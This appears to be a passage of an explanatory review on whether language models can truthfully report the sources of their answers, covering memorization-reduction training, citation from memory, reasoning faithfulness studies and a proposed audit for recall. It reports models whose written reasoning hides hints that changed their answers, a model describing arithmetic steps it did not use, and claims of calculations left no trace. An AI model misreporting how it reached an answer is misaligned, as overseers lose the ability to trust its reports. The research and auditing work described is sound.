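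A model's statement about where an answer came from can also be a learned phrase. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced models' self-descriptions through the training of Pythia and OLMo 2. A stock denial was almost absent from the initial training text but common in the small set of example conversations used later. After that training, the models' self-descriptions still varied with how the question was framed and showed no dependence on an internal state. The phrase "I worked this out from first principles" could be a similar habit.

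### Training models to avoid memorized wording

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) trained models to prefer paraphrases to memorized text. They gave each model the first 64 tokens of passages from a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages whose next 32 tokens it reproduced most closely. Another model then paraphrased these passages.

For a memorized passage x and its paraphrase y, training reduces

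−log σ(β log [P(y) ÷ P₀(y)] − β log [P(x) ÷ P₀(x)])

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under the original model. The constant β scales the difference, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. The result falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable relative to the memorized passage.

As a comparison, the researchers ran the same training on random passages, most of which the model had presumably not memorized. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

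| Measure | Before training | After training on random passages | After training on memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passages reproduced | 33.4% | 24.4% | 21.6% |
| Book passages reproduced | 15.6% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| 11-grams in creative writing that match the Pile | 17.3% | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| Openings of well-known books and poems recalled on request | 26.5% | 15.5% | 1.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can internally distinguish memorized text from paraphrases. The comparison with random passages supports this conclusion, because a general preference for the paraphrasing model's style should have developed with those passages too. But they inferred the distinction from changes in output and probability, and never asked the model to identify what it had memorized.

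The model may also have learned to avoid any highly predictable text. Among 10,000 documents kept out of this training, those with the highest initial probabilities tended to have the largest drops in probability. Without matched controls, it is unclear how many of those were memorized and how many were routine text.

A second version of the method used an instruction to permit or forbid copying. For Tulu 3 8B, a model built on Llama 3.1 8B, forbidding copying lowered reproduction of web passages from 19.9% to 7.6%. When copying was allowed, the model recalled 27.5% of the well-known openings, almost the same as the original 28.0%, so the training had left much of the memorized text in the model.

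This training reduces exact copying but doesn't make the model more honest about its sources. A paraphrase can depend on a memorized passage as much as an exact copy does, and the training doesn't teach the model to credit the passage.

### Naming a source from memory

A useful account of where an answer came from would name the source document. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could do this without a search engine. GPT-4.1 scored 93.0 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers, but none of its citations matched the right paper. On questions based on Wikipedia, 23.0% of its citations supported the claim. Wikipedia titles are easier to guess because they usually name the subject.

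The researchers then trained smaller models to connect facts with document titles. Adding a title to the end of each document helped only a little. They got better results by restating the facts in many ways and training the model to go from title to fact and from fact to title. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the share of correct citations on the scientific questions rose from 2.4% with the simpler method to 32.6%.

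A correct citation shows that a document supports an answer, but the model may have learned the fact somewhere else. Huang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using fictional documents written after the model's initial training, so a correctly cited document was probably the model's only source. In one test, about 40% of citations were correct even when many other titles resembled the answer more closely than the correct title did, so the model had learned some real links between facts and sources.

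In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) set an easier task. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to label each answer with the dataset behind it. Both models chose the right one of five datasets about 96% of the time, but a separate 1-billion-parameter classifier reached about 98%. The datasets covered very different material, including invented authors, medical advice and common misconceptions, so an answer's subject often identified its source. High accuracy on this task therefore doesn't show that a model can observe where its own answer came from.

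### Whether written reasoning matches the process

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

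Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model from December 2025. These rates depend on how the reasoning is judged, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Acknowledgment also appears more often in a model's reasoning than in its final answer. A keyword search found it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so an auditor who sees only the answers will miss most of it. Several leading models now show users only a summary of their reasoning, which makes comparisons with older results difficult.

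The overall rates may overstate how often models would acknowledge recall. Young describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A correctly remembered answer is more like a helpful hint. It is also harder to report, because the model can read a hint in its prompt, whereas a memory is stored in its parameters, so a model could acknowledge every hint and still be unable to tell when it had recalled an answer.

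Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanations with its internal activity. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but developed its own way of doing it. The model seems to have given a false explanation without having access to the process it used.

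When Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which they found no trace. When they suggested an answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it. Anthropic warns that its method captures only part of the model's computation, so the model may have done a calculation that the method missed.

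### Checking a model's account against an independent test

A reasoning log can show that a model opened a page or named a paper, but it can't rule out unmentioned sources in the training data, as with Aletheia's rediscoveries. A model can also give a complete derivation for an answer it recalled. In an example from *LogitTrace* (2025), a model given a problem reduced to a few keywords still produced the correct answer with full working.

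Invalid reasoning in a model's log doesn't prove that the model recalled its answer, either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites studies in which models gave correct answers after invalid reasoning on purpose-built maze and question-answering tasks. An auditor therefore needs a test for recall that doesn't rely on the log.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes the model's solution to a competition problem about the probability that a random set of divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator when the probability is written in lowest terms. The model correctly counted 27,904 sets out of 32,768, but then subtracted one for the empty set, which the count had already excluded. The resulting fraction is already in lowest terms and would give an answer of 60,671, but the model wrote 237, which is the correct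 answer.

Anthropic says this suggests memorization. It found that reworded questions and solutions from the competition had remained in the training data despite attempts to remove them. But the model could also have simplified the fraction earlier in the transcript, 27,904/32,768, to 109/128 and added 109 and 128 to get 237 without writing it down.

In *The Illusion of Reasoning*, Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose making a model answer immediately, without written working, and comparing its results on the original questions with its results on reworded versions that have different numbers. The changed questions show how well the model can calculate without written steps. A much better score on the originals suggests that it remembers their answers, even if it learned them from paraphrases.

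An auditor could first ask the model whether it had seen the 2025 problem and how it got the answer. The auditor would then ask for the answer many times in separate conversations, with and without the model showing its work, and do the same for several variants. Changing 2025 to 2500 would be a mistake, because the prime factors of both numbers have exponents of 2 and 4, so the answer is still 237. Changing it to 2000 gives a probability of 233/256 and an answer of 489.

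| Original, no working | Variants, no working | Variants, with working | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | The model remembers the original answer but can also solve such problems |
| Mostly right | Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | It remembers the answer and can't reliably derive it |
| Mostly right | Mostly right | Mostly right | It can calculate without written steps, so there is no sign of recall |
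| Mostly wrong | Mostly wrong | Mostly right | It needs the written steps, so it probably derived the original answer too |

The first result would leave some doubt, because a model that remembers an answer may still have derived it on a particular occasion. In the Opus 4.5 case, the mismatch between the last step and the answer would make recall more likely. Lan and colleagues designed their test for whole benchmarks, so judging a single problem would require many variants of similar difficulty. Their way of building variants also works only for questions with numbers to change. For a proof, an auditor would have to rely more on disguised versions of the problem and literature searches.

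If the model had claimed to derive 237 and the tests pointed to recall, its account would probably be false. To call the account dishonest, the auditor would also need evidence that the model had access to the answer's true origin. One strong sign would be a reasoning log that identifies the competition problem and its answer, followed by a final reply in which the model claims to have solved the problem from scratch.
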